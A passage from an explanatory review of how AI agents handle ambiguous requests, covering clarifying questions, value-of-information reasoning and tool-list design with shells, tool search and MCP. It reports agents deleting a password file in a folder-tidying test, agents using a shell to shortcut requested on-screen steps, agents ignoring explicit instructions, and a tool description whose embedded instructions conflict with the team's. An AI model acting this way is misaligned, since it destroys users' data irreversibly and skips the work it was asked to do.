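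Some of the failures came from the simulated users' answers. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. An agent that received the original instruction asked nothing and succeeded. Real people can also give mistaken answers, but their answers aren't checked against a hidden correct one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which questions agents choose to ask than about how much good answers would help.

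Asking questions could have prevented only some of the failures. Among runs that scored lower than with the original request, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent attempted something the user had mentioned but got it wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

These results suggest that an agent should neither ask as often as possible nor wait until it has no idea what to do. Decision theory offers a more precise rule, based on the value of information. A question is worth asking if the expected benefit of acting on the answer is greater than the cost of asking. Written in terms of losses, an agent should ask when:

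expected loss if it acts now − expected loss if it acts on the answer > cost of asking

This version of the folder request uses invented figures for the user's time. Answering a question takes one minute. If the agent moves files that the user wanted deleted, the user needs two minutes to notice and correct it. If it permanently deletes files that the user wanted to keep, replacing them takes 100 minutes. The example also assumes that an answer always reveals the right reading, so acting on it takes no more of the user's time.

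With a probability of 0.4 that the user wants deletion, moving the files has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes, and deleting them has one of 0.6 × 100 = 60 minutes. Moving them costs less than a one-minute question, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The decision changes as deletion becomes more likely:

| Probability that the user wants deletion | Expected loss from moving | Expected loss from deleting | Cost of asking | Best choice |
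|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 60 | 1 | Move |
| 0.73 | 1.5 | 27 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | Delete |

With these numbers, the agent can move files without asking if reorganising is the more likely reading. It should delete them without asking only if it is more than 99% sure. In the earlier example, the agent asked in the first case and deleted in the second because its fixed threshold of 0.7 didn't depend on whether the user could undo a mistake.

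The agent's tools also affect this calculation. If it has no tool for moving files, it loses the low-risk option. With a 0.4 probability that the user wants deletion, it should then ask, or at least leave the files alone. Asking is of little use, however, when the agent can't act on any of the likely answers. An agent that can only format text would do better to explain that it can neither delete nor sort files than to ask which the user wants.

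The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are sound. If the agent wrongly puts the probability that the user wants deletion at 0.995 because a default package included delete tools, it will delete without asking. Calculating the value of information therefore doesn't correct for the tools' influence, although a large penalty for permanent mistakes makes the agent harder to steer into one.

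*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that applies this rule without any training. It first has a language model list several things the user might mean and estimate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the agent would do after each one. The agent asks the best question if its value, minus a penalty for making the user read and answer it, is higher than that of the best immediate action.

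In cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked about one-fifth as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

REVOIR accounts for the chance that a user will correct a mistake unprompted. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user reject a wrong answer and explain what they had meant. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its answer was final, while the other methods needed more. This supports the reasoning in the folder example, where a wrong move does little harm because the user can correct it.

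Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low". It seems to have used the extra reasoning to work on its answer instead of to check whether it had understood the question. REVOIR also has limits. It considers only one question ahead, and in the cooking tasks it had to finish asking before it began to act. Its results come from simulated users.

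### Training agents to ask

A system like REVOIR has to simulate the consequences of a question every time it considers asking one. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead trains a model to estimate those consequences in advance, by running the same conversation more than once.

The method stops a conversation partway and continues it in two ways, several times each. In one set of continuations, the agent first asks a particular question. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something itself. The user's hidden goal is the same in both. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

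value of the question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

If, for example, the agent succeeded in three of four attempts after asking a question and in two of four without asking, the question would have a value of 0.25. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict these values. The agent learns from the same attempts, so it improves both at choosing questions and at using the answers. Huang and colleagues repeat the process throughout training because a question's usefulness can change with the agent's abilities. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

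They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it in ten settings against 13 other methods. It had the highest average score in all ten. The largest gain was on travel planning, where it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. In judging whether an instruction needed clarification, it scored 84.0%, and the next best method scored 77.5%. The lead was often much smaller. On airline customer service it scored 35.0% against 33.3%, a difference within the variation between repeated training runs.

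When the researchers removed the controller after training, the agent still scored 59.5% on travel planning, so most of the improvement was in the agent itself.

The researchers also compared a question's value with how much it reveals about the user, which is what Deng and colleagues rewarded. These can differ. If an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times, learning the user's favourite airline wouldn't help it choose, but learning the latest acceptable arrival time would. When Huang and colleagues used the amount of information to decide which questions to try during training, results improved in four of six settings but fell by 3.3 points on airline service and 2.0 on telephone support. Using the question's predicted value gave better results in all six.

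This approach is harder to use outside a laboratory, because real users won't replay the same conversation several times. The agent also had to choose its guided questions from a fixed program's list, which might not include the question a user's request calls for.

A simpler approach is to reward or penalise the decision to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It earned nothing for not asking about a clear one. A separate reward measured how much the user's reply helped to predict the correct answer.

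On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. The original model, prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked more often on clear questions (41.0%) than on ambiguous ones (32.9%). These tests did not involve tool use, and this kind of training requires someone to label each example.

Even the trained model would probably often ask for clarification needlessly in practice, because most questions people ask are clear. Only 16% of those in this collection were ambiguous. If the test questions had the same mix, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous questions in every 1,000 and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three-fifths of its requests would be unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The extra requests might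 be a nuisance in an agent that looks up figures but worthwhile in one that permanently deletes files.

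## Shorter tool lists, tools fetched on demand and general-purpose tools

Asking the user helps only if the agent notices that a request is unclear. Developers often try to prevent mistakes earlier by changing the toolset. They can cut the list to a few tools, have the agent fetch tools when it needs them, or replace most tools with a general one such as a shell, which runs typed commands. Each design gives the model fewer tool definitions, and each has raised success rates or lowered costs in some tests. But those tests rarely recorded what the agent took a request to mean, so they are only indirect evidence about misreadings.

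### How tools interfere with each other

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when they are available together. The agent may take more steps, cost more to run, recover badly from errors or fail altogether.

Their example is a team of agents that can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser, typed commands or an MCP server. Any one of these might work on its own. But switching to another version of the code in the browser doesn't switch it on the command line, so agents that mix methods can lose track of which version they are working on.

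The researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers to see how common the conditions for interference are. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. They found name clashes involving 775 tools, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the survey, Easterbrook and Payne advise server developers to expose as few tools as possible. They note that OpenAI accepts at most 128 tools and recommends fewer than 20.

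The survey measured the servers, not the mistakes agents made with them. It also found that sixteen tools returned more than 128,000 tokens in a single response, enough to overflow the context of some models. A shorter tool list wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

Extra tools can also bring extra instructions. Microsoft (2026) describes an extension whose tool description tells the agent always to use version 3 of a software kit, while the team's own instructions specify version 2. The model sees both, so it may use version 3 against the team's instructions, even when the request itself is clear. Removing the tool would prevent this conflict.

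### Cutting the list

*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes how GitHub shortened the tool list for its coding assistant, Copilot, which had about 40 built-in tools in the Visual Studio Code editor. GitHub chose a core set of 13 using performance data and how often the assistant called each tool. On software benchmarks, agents with the full set solved 2 to 5 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with the core set. In live use, the shorter list cut the average time to a complete response by 400 milliseconds.

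These figures measure accuracy and speed. GitHub also observed that agents with the full list ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls. Ignoring an instruction could mean the agent misread it, but an agent can also understand an instruction and still fail to follow it, and GitHub gives no counts.

The agent could still do almost everything it could before the list was shortened, because GitHub put the other built-in tools into four groups that the model can open when needed, and the core set includes a tool for running commands. The result supports showing the model fewer tool definitions, but it doesn't show that an agent improves when it loses abilities.

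*InData* (2025) provides evidence against shortening tool lists too much. Its data-analysis agents normally had 100 tools. When the researchers reran questions with only the tools used in a verified solution, smaller models did better but large models did worse. The large models may have been able to reach answers in other ways, using tools the short list left out.

In the experiment with planted decoy tools, adding more kinds of decoy reduced errors for most of the commercial models. The number of tools therefore poorly predicts how many mistakes an agent will make, unless the developer also considers the model and what the tools are.

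A shorter list can leave the agent with only a tool that doesn't suit the folder request. Suppose a developer's records show that agents use the text-formatting tool every day and the move and delete tools once a month, so the developer keeps only the formatting tool. When a user then types "Clean up the report folder", the agent can no longer choose wrongly between deleting and sorting, but it might open every report and fix the headings, or refuse.

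This outcome is an inference, because the experiments with one narrow or ill-fitting tool measured refusals and wrong calls on clear requests, and none of them shortened a longer list. The new mistake would probably do less harm, since a user can restore a heading more easily than a deleted report. A shorter list could therefore reduce the harm from misreadings even if they remain as common.

### Does the model overlook the right tool?

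Models can choose the wrong tool even when they give the correct one the most attention. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, measured how much attention three small open models gave to each tool definition as each model attempted 300 BFCL tasks. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 attempts. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool received more attention than any other, compared with about 21% expected if attention had nothing to do with which tool was correct. This is evidence against the common explanation that models make mistakes with long lists because they give too little attention to the right tool.

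Chen then compared ways of correcting the choice. Some changed the prompt, and others changed the model's internal processing. All of them relied on the experimenter knowing which tool was correct:

| Change | Wrong choices corrected (%) | Right choices spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the correct tool to the top of the list | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Listing the correct tool twice | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Making the correct tool's name more likely in the output | 59.1 | 0.0 |
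| Increasing attention to the correct tool | 90.9 | 2.7 |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards the correct tool | 90.9 | 1.9 |

Making the correct tool more prominent in the prompt fixed fewer than one failure in five. Chen concludes that the models usually register the right tool but fail to choose it. Experiments on unneeded and unsuitable tools found similar gaps between a model's internal signals and its actions.

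Chen's method of measuring these choices probably inflated the number of failures. The software compared the probabilities the models gave to each tool's name, rather than having them write a call as usual. Measured this way, the models chose correctly 78.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% when they wrote their calls freely. The internal changes corrected only the choice of tool, not the details the model filled in.

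The study is weak evidence about long lists, because a chance rate of 21% implies only about five tools per task. In a separate test, one small model's accuracy fell from 55% to 37% as the list grew. Extra tools might make a model more likely to choose the wrong one even when it has noticed the right one, in which case shortening the list would still help.

### Deciding which tools to keep

A developer who wants a shorter list needs some way to decide what to remove. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose marginal tool utility, which measures how much a single tool call changes the chance that the agent completes its task correctly. For the call numbered i:

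Δᵢ = P(correct after calls 1 to i) − P(correct after calls 1 to i − 1)

If the chance of success is 0.5 before a call and 0.6 after it, the call has a utility of 0.1. Estimating these probabilities properly would take many repeated runs, so Iskandar and Gamez asked GPT-5.4 to judge only whether each call helped. They count a tool as useful if more than half of its calls helped.

They tested this on 25 tasks in which an agent had to repair faulty software. Besides its basic coding tools, the agent could search the software's logs, the developers' chat messages and their record of planned work and known problems:

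| Tool | GPT-5.3-Codex: helpful calls | GPT-5.3-Codex: other calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro: helpful calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro: other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 52 | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| Chat messages | 7 | 42 | 3 | 20 |
| Work records | 23 | 53 | 3 | 31 |

By this standard, only the log tool was worth keeping. When Iskandar and Gamez removed the other two, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nine tasks instead of eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine both times. The average share of calls that helped rose from 36% to 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 37% to 59% for Gemini. Removing the log tool as well reduced the number of tasks solved to six for GPT-5.3-Codex and five for Gemini.

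The results fit the predictions, but differences of a few tasks out of 25 are weak evidence. The count also doesn't measure how much each call helped. GPT-5.3-Codex's searches of the work records helped 23 times, and one of those could have supplied a clue available nowhere else. All three tools could only read information, so the experiment doesn't test the method on tools that change or delete things.

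Marginal tool utility also misses any effect a tool has without being called. A delete tool could influence how the agent reads "clean up" even if the agent then asks a question or chooses another tool. To include such effects, a developer would have to compare whole runs with and without the tool, scoring each against what the user wanted:

value of listing a tool = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

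In the earlier folder example, the developer can't judge whether to list the delete tool without knowing whether the agent will ask before using it. Suppose there is a 0.73 probability that the user wants the files deleted. Without a delete tool, the agent moves the files, for an expected loss of about 1.5 minutes. If the agent has the tool and asks first, the user loses only the one minute needed to answer, so listing the tool saves about half a minute. If the agent deletes without asking, the expected loss is 27 minutes, over 25 minutes more than without the tool.

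### Fetching tools when needed

Tool retrieval keeps a large collection available but shows the agent only a few tools at a time. In Anthropic's version, described in *Tool search tool*, the model writes the search. Claude first sees the search tool and any tools the developer has chosen to keep loaded. It then enters keywords or a text pattern, which the system matches against the other tools' names, descriptions and parameters. By default, the search returns up to five tools, and their full definitions are added to the conversation. If nothing matches, it returns an empty list.

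In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic describes a setup in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation began. It reports that retrieving tools through search reduces token use by 85%. In its internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose with tool search from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

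Retrieval eliminated about 49% of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's. The newer model gained fewer points, but it also had fewer errors to remove, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that retrieval matters less as models improve. Anthropic's current documentation still warns that Claude becomes worse at choosing tools when it has more than 30 to 50.

GitHub's system can search for tools before the model does anything. It converts the user's request and each tool's description into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and gives the model the tools whose descriptions match the request most closely. In GitHub's benchmarks, when the model needed a tool, it already had the right one 94.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when a language model chose the tools and 69.0% with a fixed default list.

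These figures are about which tools the model could see. In live use, GitHub measured the share of the model's calls that went to tools the system had already made visible, which rose from 19% to 72%. A call based on a misreading could count as a success on this measure. If the system supplies a delete tool and the agent deletes files that the user wanted sorted, the call would still count because the tool was already visible.

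### How long should the shortlist be?

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, studied the length of the list that a retrieval system produces. A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but part of that improvement is only chance. To allow for this, they use a measure called bits over random:

bits over random = log₂(success rate ÷ success rate by chance)

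Repantis and colleagues trained a program to choose how many tools to show for each request from a collection of 370. Its lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one 90.3% of the time. Always showing the 50 highest-ranked tools included it 90.8% of the time, so the program was far more selective for almost the same coverage. A random list of 50 would include the right tool 13.5% of the time. Measured as the base-2 logarithm of the improvement over a random list of the same length, selectivity was about 2.7 bits for the 50-tool lists and about 5.5 bits for the program's lists.

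Shorter lists also helped the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with lists of varying length, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. Some of that gain could come from lists with a single tool, which leave the model nothing to choose. But the gain was larger, 76.8% against 60.9%, on requests where the right tool was listed but not first. Those lists must have had at least two tools, so they are better evidence that having fewer alternatives helped the model.

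However, a short list may leave out the right tool. With a better ranking method, the program learned to show only 1.4 tools on average, and it included the right one 85.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a fixed list of five. In another test, with a much larger collection, the program sometimes showed more than five tools. It therefore found 16.7% of the right tools ranked sixth to twentieth, all of which a fixed list of five would miss.

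*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a similar problem with long lists of documents, where showing a model 100 items instead of 10 lowered its accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. It argues that this result extends to tools but does not test that in a separate experiment.

### When the search settles the reading

Every request in these tests had a right tool, but the right tool for "Clean up the report folder" depends on what the user wants. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), a study of filtering tool lists, one task is to update an existing calendar event, and one of the decoys is a tool for creating a new one. A filter can safely remove that decoy only if it is already clear which of the two the user meant.

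With GitHub's design, the search system could determine how the agent reads a request before the agent sees any alternatives. If the delete tool's description contains the phrase "clean up" and the sorting tool's does not, a short list might include only the delete tool. The agent then has little reason to suspect that another tool would suit a different reading. The meeting-invitation error described earlier shows that a search can rank tools in this way, but it is an inference that the agent would then misread an ambiguous request.

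With Anthropic's design, the agent may decide what an ambiguous request means when it writes its search for tools. If it searches for "delete files", it will probably find delete tools. If it searches for "folder", it could find tools for deleting, moving and renaming. The agent writes the search before it sees the other tools' definitions, so a delete tool among them can't influence that first interpretation. The search text also gives researchers some evidence of what the agent thought the user wanted at that point. However, Claude can reuse the tools it finds for the rest of the conversation, so one search could affect how it reads later requests.

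In a third design, described in Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026), the model first sees the name and description of every tool it can load later, but not the parameters. An agent given the folder request would see both the delete tool and the sorting tool before it searched. It could notice that they serve different goals, but their descriptions could also influence how it reads the request, as they could on an ordinary list.

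An agent may not have to retrieve every tool it uses. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line version lists a shell among the tools that are always loaded. An agent could use the shell to delete the old reports without looking for a delete tool.

### Replacing specialised tools with a shell

A shell can replace dozens of tools with one. Its main parameter is a command, which the agent writes itself. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared a shell with specialised tools on two sets of office tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law. The specialised list had 60 tools for the first and 20 for the second. The table gives average scores in percent:

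| Tools available | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and specialised tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Programs that could use only the specialised tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |

The shell did better on task success than the specialised tools in every comparison and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. These results don't show that a list of one tool is easier to choose from, because a shell can also do things the specialised tools can't.

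Comparing the second and third rows of the table is a better test of list length. Adding up to 60 specialised tools to the shell made no detectable difference to the overall scores, but with Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany it raised the average number of tokens per task from 264,000 to 569,000. For these strong models, the extra definitions seem mostly to have made tasks more expensive. Mak and colleagues wrote most of those tools as a single set, so the result may not apply to a list of clashing tools from different servers.

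### The same actions in a different format

In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered agents the same actions either as MCP tools or as typed commands, to separate what an agent can do from how its tools look. The typed commands covered only actions that the MCP version also offered, so the agent did not have a full shell. Six models did household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in simulated environments.

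In 94.3% of 2,004 matched pairs of runs, the command and MCP versions eventually differed in the action the agent chose, the errors it made or how it recovered. Neither format was always better. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP tools on household tasks, but 59.5 and 64.4 on shopping tasks, where MCP tools also led it to click more and search less.

Replacing named tools with commands can change an agent's behaviour even when its abilities stay the same. It is less clear whether this changes how the agent interprets a request, because a model can try to make the same purchase by clicking or by searching.

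### Does a shell change what the agent thinks the task is?

The closest evidence comes from *MyPCBench* (2026), a set of 184 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the researchers gave these agents a shell without guidance, they tended to work out an answer with commands and stop, without carrying out the on-screen steps the user had requested. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.5 scored about 24 points lower with the shell than without it.

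The agent acted as if the user wanted an answer instead of a completed procedure. It may have read the request differently, or it may have understood the request and taken a shortcut; the score doesn't show which. The researchers added an instruction to treat the shell and the screen as complementary, and to use the shell only for reading and calculating.

GitHub had a similar experience with an agent that reviews proposed changes to code. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company replaced the agent's specialised search tools with more general ones that Copilot already used elsewhere. Reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems. The agent started browsing the whole project, as a general coding assistant might, instead of investigating the proposed change.

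The general tools came with instructions written for a coding assistant. When GitHub rewrote these to tell the agent to start from the change and look for specific evidence, the average cost of a review fell to about 20% below that of the original system, with no loss of quality. The instructions weren't the only initial difference between the two systems, because the old tools also returned more surrounding code. But the agent was still using the general tools when the cost fell, which is good evidence that the instructions mattered. GitHub measured the cost and quality of reviews, and inferred from records of the agent's actions that it had been approaching the job in the wrong way.

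### The folder request with a shell

A shell can serve every reading of "Clean up the report folder" except perhaps those that need human judgement about the reports. If a developer would supply a shell whether users wanted files deleted or reorganised, then under the probability rule it shouldn't affect the agent's reading. A shell so avoids the problem of a delete tool whose name or description happens to match the user's words.

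The agent still has to choose, but it now does so in the command it writes. It could use either of these:

```sh
rm reports/*draft*
mkdir reports/old && mv reports/*draft* reports/old/
```

The first command permanently deletes every file with "draft" in its name, and the second moves those files into a new folder. Both use the same tool, so researchers can't tell which reading the agent acted on unless the log records the command as well as the tool's name. Training might also make the agent more likely to use one command than the other, though nobody appears to have measured this with an ambiguous request.

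Removing a delete tool from the list provides no protection if the agent still has a shell. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) explains that MCP exposes only the operations a developer has declared, while a shell gives the agent full capability by default. Agents may also prefer the shell to the tools a developer provides. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with a shell on one software task, and only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively.

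In the folder-tidying test, three of four coding agents with general commands deleted a file of passwords. The test didn't compare them with agents given narrower tools, so it can't establish that the shell caused the deletions. Mak and colleagues recommend against using a shell alone unless its effects can be isolated. For the folder request, the agent could work on a copy of the reports and show the user the result before replacing the originals. It might still delete files the user wanted sorted, but the user could reject the change without losing anything.
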